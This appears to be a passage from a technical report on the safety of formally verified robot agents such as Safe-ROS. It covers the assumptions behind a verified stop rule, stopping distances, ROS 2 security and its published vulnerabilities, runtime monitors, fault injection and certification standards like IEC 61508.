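In the system of Chae and colleagues, even a correct policy does not guarantee that the robot stays out of forbidden zones. The zones affect the route that Nav2 plans, but not the local controller that steers the robot along it, so a robot that swerves around a barrel could enter one. The trials on a real TurtleBot3 used correct policies, so they tested the navigation but not the translation.

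*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) traced similar errors in a simulated fleet of twenty robots. In one case, an operator asked for a column, but the language model's plan placed the robots side by side. The structural check accepted the plan, and the robots lined up that way. The path planner then rejected the next move because it found no route for the formation's leader. The planner was checking for space to move, not whether the formation matched the operator's request, so in an open hall the robots could have driven off in the wrong formation.

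In another run, the system reported that all robots had arrived while robot 0 was still at its starting position. During replanning, the software had removed robot 0 from the list it used to check arrivals. The report was correct for the shortened list but not for the operator's command. Tuzov and colleagues recommend comparing the final assignments, goals and reported outcome with the original command.

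## What can still go wrong when every check passes?

Suppose the inspection robot's agent passes the stronger check □(**B** too_close → ◇**A** stop_moving), so whenever it believes it is too close to something, it eventually commands a stop. The plant operator wants the robot not to hit anything. Getting from that result to a safe robot takes at least seven more assumptions, and each can fail while the result stays true:

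1. **The sensor detects the obstacle.** A glass wall lets most of the laser beam through, so the agent never believes `too_close` and the robot hits the wall.
2. **The software computes the right percept.** Many LiDARs can't measure very short distances. If the node that produces /scan leaves out readings below 10 centimetres, a barrel vanishes from the scan as the robot approaches, and the smallest distance never falls below the 5-centimetre threshold.
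3. **The stop command arrives in time.** It can wait behind a slow callback or get lost on the way. The Safe-ROS agent's plan sends it only once.
4. **Nothing else drives the wheels.** An engineer leaves a joystick program running, which publishes 0.3 metres per second ten times a second directly to the motor driver. The safety system sends a zero, and a tenth of a second later the wheels turn again.
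5. **The agent keeps running.** The agent and the planner share a computer. If the planner uses up the memory, the operating system may shut down the agent's Java program to free some, and the planner drives on unsupervised.
6. **The rule covers the danger.** At the top of a staircase there is no obstacle in the scan, so a robot that drives off the edge has obeyed the rule.
7. **Stopping is safe.** The robot may stop in a fire door and block the way out.

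If each of the seven assumptions held in 99% of dangerous approaches, independently of the others, all seven would hold in about 93% of approaches (0.99⁷). Roughly one approach in 15 would go wrong even with a perfect agent. The 99% is only an illustration, and real failures are not independent, because a crashed computer can break several assumptions at once.

The last assumption is weakest for robots with legs. A wheeled robot on a level floor stands still when its motors stop, but a four-legged one has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second. In the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) warns that a 50-millisecond communication delay can make such a robot miss a step on a staircase and fall. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second has about as much energy as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. The 50-millisecond figure probably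 matters less for a robot that plans its own footsteps. Only 15 of the survey's roughly 130 sources contain direct evidence from four-legged robots.

### How far does the robot travel before it stops?

A robot keeps moving at full speed until it starts to brake, and then needs some distance to slow down. For a stationary obstacle, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay between the moment the obstacle comes within the threshold and the start of braking, and a the deceleration. The following table uses illustrative values, a delay of 0.15 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared:

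| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.03 m | 0.02 m | 0.05 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.075 m | 0.125 m | 0.20 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.50 m | 0.65 m |

With these values, a 5-centimetre trigger is enough only at speeds up to 0.2 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot hits the barrel a tenth of a second after the trigger, before it has begun to brake.

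Even a speed of 0.2 metres per second leaves no margin. The stopping distance rises to 8 centimetres if the delay doubles to 0.3 seconds, or to 7 centimetres if dust on the floor halves the deceleration instead. The delay also has to include the wait for the next scan. With a LiDAR that scans ten times a second, that wait can take 0.1 of the 0.15 seconds before any software runs.

Engineers can fix this in the Java environment, which could read the robot's speed from /odom and add `too_close` whenever the smallest distance is below d plus a margin. The agent's program and the result of the model check would stay the same, so AJPF would have passed the agent with any threshold, even one millimetre.

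### Access control for the motor topic

ROS 2 can stop the forgotten joystick program from publishing. Security was not a priority in the first version of ROS, as *SROS2* (2022) recounts, but DDS, the communication standard beneath ROS 2, has its own security specification. ROS 2 uses three parts of it, which Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, describe:

- **Authentication:** each participant, the DDS unit of communication, proves its identity with a certificate from an authority that the robot's owner controls.
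- **Access control:** a signed file lists the topics on which the participant may publish and those to which it may subscribe.
- **Encryption:** other programs on the network can't read the messages.

By default, ROS 2 nodes exchange messages in plain text. Once the owner turns on security and lets only the orchestrator publish on the motor driver's topic, the driver no longer accepts commands from the joystick. This protects against honest mistakes as well as attackers. Safe-ROS can't use this protection yet because it runs on ROS 1.

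Permissions belong to participants, and ROS 2 can map several nodes to one participant. If the planner shares a participant with the orchestrator, the planner can also publish on the motor topic. A bridge to ROS 1 nodes also weakens the protection, because programs on the ROS 1 side need no certificate.

A similar problem arises when an agent connects through rosbridge, because the certificate identifies rosbridge rather than the program at the other end of the WebSocket. Unless the developer restricts rosbridge, any program that can connect to it can publish whatever rosbridge is allowed to publish. Schott and colleagues built an alternative, ROS2 Connect, to prevent this. Its server handles only authentication messages until the client presents a valid token, and then forwards only the topics, services and actions on a fixed list.

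Deng and colleagues tested the security features of ROS 2 with model checking, the method AJPF applies to agents. They extracted the communication functions from more than 500,000 lines of ROS 2 code, modelled them in a formal language and ran a model checker. They assumed that the owner had configured everything correctly and that an attacker controlled one robot in a fleet and held its valid certificate. The model checker found four vulnerabilities that could let the attacker bypass access control to send commands to other robots, read messages without permission, or obtain the system's security settings.

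The attacks worked in simulation and on physical robots, where a single malicious robot could bring down the whole system. The ROS 2 maintainers acknowledged the findings. In July 2022 they added certificate revocation to the development version, according to the project page *secure sros2* (2022). Revocation lets an owner withdraw permissions from a robot that someone has taken over, but only if the owner notices the takeover.

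DDS security also relies on the operating system being secure, as DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) point out in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*. They attacked DDS security with a program that spied on the encryption library and by altering the file that specifies where DDS finds its security data.

Tenable's *CVE-2024-29450* lists a weakness in the access control of the Humble release that would let attackers run their own code, but notes that several third parties dispute it for lack of evidence. Even when access control works, it only determines who may send a command. If the planner has permission to publish, its commands arrive intact even when they would drive the robot into a wall.

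### Separate computers and different sensors

A safety program on its own processor keeps running when the planner's computer fails. In June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos, a platform for robots. Its computing module contains a "safety island", a processor with its own power supply, clocks, inputs and outputs. The large AI programs run on the rest of the module.

Moving the Safe-ROS agent to such a processor would not be simple. Gwendolen's interpreter needs a Java virtual machine, which small safety processors usually don't run. Engineers could quickly rewrite the one-plan agent in C, but then the program on the robot would not be the one AJPF checked.

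An ultrasonic sensor would help with the glass wall because glass reflects sound, and so would a bumper with a contact switch if the robot moves slowly enough. A second computer doesn't help if it reads the same LiDAR. The second sensor should fail under different conditions from the first, so another LiDAR of the same model adds little.

NVIDIA's platform can also use cameras on the walls of a building. A monitor checks the camera images for blocked lenses, lost connections and scenes unlike the training data, such as when the lights have dimmed. Another component discards events that arrive too late. If the images become unreliable, the robot falls back on its own sensors.

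In one application, though, the cameras switch off protection. Autonomous forklifts loading a trailer often detect its walls as obstacles and stop, so the system mutes the forklift's own safety functions while the cameras show nobody in the loading area. This speeds up loading but leaves any worker the cameras miss without the forklift's usual protection. The testing company TÜV Rheinland inspected the concept. NVIDIA's description gives no figure for how often the cameras miss a person.

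### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers can write monitors for many of the assumptions, as they do for the robot's behaviour. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a robot carry two models. The "safety model" contains the assumptions under which a regulator approved the robot, and the "self model" describes how each component should behave. The agent compares the running system with both. If a sensor that should send 20 updates a second sends only 10, the agent can infer a fault, then tell the operator or use another sensor.

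Wrong data is harder to detect when it arrives at the right rate. Scans of a glass wall, for example, arrive on time and look normal even though they are wrong.

Three monitors would be fairly easy to add to the inspection robot. The first would reject scans that are too old. *SoK* (2025), a review of security for humanoid robots, notes that DDS can do part of this itself, because its deadline and lifespan settings limit how long stale messages remain in use. The second would query ROS 2 for the number of nodes publishing on the motor topic and stop the robot if there were more than one. The third would measure the deceleration on /odom at every stop. If the deceleration fell from 1 to 0.5 metres per second squared, the monitor could lower the speed limit before the next barrel.

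None of these monitors can check whether the rule itself is right. A person has to compare the rule with the dangers on the site to discover that it omits the staircase.

### Injecting faults

In fault injection, testers break parts of the system on purpose and observe what the robot does. Benjumea and colleagues plan such tests for Safe-ROS, along with a larger programme of simulations and physical trials. For the assumptions above, a test plan might begin like this:

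| Fault | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Shut down the agent's program during a drive | Stop within a fixed time |
| Send the same old scan again and again | Stop once the scan's timestamp is too old |
| Delay every stop command by 0.3 seconds | Still stop before it reaches the obstacle |
| Publish a velocity command from another program | Ignore the command |
| Put a sheet of glass in the robot's path | Stop because a different sensor detects it |

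The Safe-ROS prototype, as its paper describes it, would fail the first test, because its orchestrator lets the robot drive by default.

The number of tests limits what testing can establish. If a robot passes all of n independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 successful stops, the bound is 1%, provided the tests resemble the robot's real work. For catastrophic failures in aviation, Fisher and colleagues give a typical limit of one per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Regulators therefore also examine how a system was designed and built.

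### What does certification establish?

Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. An independent body decides whether a system complies with the regulations, usually with the help of standards written by expert panels. A certificate means that a robot counts as safe enough under the law, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot is safe.

IEC 61508 is the most general of these standards for electronic safety systems. Its family also includes IEC 61513 for nuclear plants, ISO 26262 for cars, and IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 for machinery, according to *OSS for Safety Critical Systems* (Ahmann, 2026). IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A SIL 3 function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

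Engineers calculate that figure from random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard sets requirements for how people specify, write and check it. Formal methods are among the techniques it recommends. A proof about the agent can therefore count as evidence, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

Safe-ROS fits this scheme better than a robot whose planner must itself be safe, because engineers can fully specify its small safety function. But Benjumea and colleagues would also need to add the independence their prototype lacks and explain convincingly which states are safe, how the robot recovers and which faults it tolerates.

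Fisher and colleagues found in 2018 that standards mostly ignored autonomy. Certification usually assumed that engineers could list all hazards in advance and that the list would stay the same over the system's life. This assumption is doubtful for a robot that makes its own choices in a changing building.

Newer standards have begun to address this. Benjumea and colleagues point to IEEE 7009-2024, which sets out principles for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A working group is preparing a companion, P7009.1, on how to intervene when such a system behaves abnormally. NVIDIA mentions ISO/IEC TS 22440, a standard in preparation on functional safety and AI.

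The third edition of ISO 10218-1 (2025) contains safety requirements for industrial robots, which are essentially robot arms. The standard is therefore more relevant to an arm on a moving base than to the Scout Mini.

### Who checks the model checker?

If AJPF had a bug, it could pass an agent that never stops the robot. IEC 61508 therefore asks for evidence about the tools as well, and sorts them into three classes:

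- **T1:** tools whose output can't affect the safety of the program, such as a text editor.
- **T2:** tools for testing or verification, which can miss an error but can't introduce one.
- **T3:** tools that produce part of the running program, such as a compiler.

AJPF and Dafny would presumably be T2 as Safe-ROS uses them. Tools that generate code for the robot, such as RoboSC and the Copilot compiler, look more like T3, because a bug in them could put an error into the robot's software.

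Qualification takes time and money. Demaitre (2026) reports in *Fennec Engineering earns T2 qualification for Advanced Safety Acceleration Platform* that the company spent a year on the T2 qualification of its safety development platform. A university group that maintains a model checker for a small community will rarely have the staff for this.

Industry has qualified tools, but they check different things. Qt Group sells a code analyser, Axivion, with a certificate for development up to SIL 4 and a kit for qualifying it in a customer's own toolchain. It checks C and C++ code against coding rules, which can prevent many common errors, but it can't determine whether an agent stops the robot whenever it believes an obstacle is too close. For now, a developer may have to choose between a tool that an assessor will readily accept and one that checks the property the operator cares about. It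 seems sensible to use both, the research tool to find faults early and the qualified one to supply formal evidence.

### Space ROS

Space ROS, the version of ROS 2 for spacecraft, is the ROS 2 community's effort towards certification. It adds tools that produce the evidence needed to meet aerospace standards, in particular NASA's NPR 7150.2 and the aviation software standard DO-178C. Its documentation lists two NASA code analysers, Cobra and IKOS, and two requirements tools, Doorstop and FRET. Doorstop stores written requirements alongside the source code and checks that engineers can trace them from one level of detail to the next. Benjumea and colleagues used FRET for the stopping rule.

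Space ROS also measures a demanding kind of test coverage, MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "stop if too close or low on battery", three tests are enough:

| Too close? | Battery low? | Stop? |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the obstacle, and comparing the first and third isolates the effect of the battery. With ten conditions, engineers often need only 11 tests instead of 1,024. The tests still cover only the conditions in the code, so they would not reveal that someone had left one out, such as a check for the staircase.

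These tools don't make Space ROS itself certified. Space ROS's *Frequently Asked Questions* call it a "partial solution" and leave it to users to ensure that their flight software meets the mission's needs. Perez (2024) reports in *Space ROS* that the project was still evaluating its compliance with NPR 7150.2 in December 2024.

The project remains active. Space ROS (2026) announced a release in January, with versions of Nav2 and MoveIt 2 built on it, and planned another for the end of April. PickNik (2026), a robotics company that contributes to Space ROS, says NASA's Fly Foundational Robots mission will use the software for a robot arm in low Earth orbit.

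### Certified products based on ROS 2

Companies sell ROS 2-compatible software that is certified, mostly under the car industry's standard. Apex.AI's product page *Apex.Grace* lists certification to ISO 26262 ASIL D, the standard's highest level. In a statement on the Open Source Robotics Alliance website, Apex.AI describes Apex.Grace as a fork of ROS 2, a separate version that the company develops itself. According to the press release *Apex.AI and QNX Team Up to Fast-Track Deterministic AI* (2025), the company's Apex.OS now works with QNX 8.0, an operating system for safety-critical devices. This would help with the problem that Safe-ROS runs on an uncertified operating system.

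eProsima certified only the communication layer. Its Safe DDS 3.0 also meets ASIL D, works with ROS 2 and already runs in a commercial depth camera.

These products mainly strengthen the third assumption, that messages arrive in time. In *How Apex.AI Certified ROS 2 According to ISO 26262 ASIL-D* (Pangercic, 2021), Apex.AI presented its certificate as a starting point for customers who want to certify their own driving software. The customer's nodes still need their own evidence. A certified layer would deliver the scan on time even though the scan misses the glass wall. A nuclear operator would also have to show that evidence prepared for cars meets the nuclear standard.

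A certified platform can also include parts that are not ready for safety functions. NVIDIA offers robotics middleware with Halos but states that the middleware is not yet for safety applications. NVIDIA's laboratory inspects how customers have integrated the platform, and an outside agency then certifies the finished product. This outside certification matters because NVIDIA has an interest in the result.

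The standard version of ROS 2 will probably stay uncertified for some time. OSRF's *Open Robotics Technology Strategy for 2026* prioritises support for AI-driven robots, ease of use and modern development tools. Functional-safety certification is not among the priorities, although the plan includes machine-readable lists of software components, partly to meet new legal rules. Ahmann sees a basic conflict between safety standards, which rely on planned stages and traceable documents, and open-source projects, which centre on code that many people change together.

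A group that includes the company Polymath Robotics is trying to reduce this conflict by sharing the documents too. *Open Source Safety Consortium*, a forum post from September 2026, describes hazard analyses, requirements, tests and known gaps that developers publish and update alongside the code. The first example is a device that brings a machine to a protective stop. It is meant to match the rigour of SIL 3 but has no certificate yet. According to the post, a haul truck using the device would still need its own braking evidence. The truck's deceleration depends on the load, the tyres and the road, so each operator has to measure it on site.
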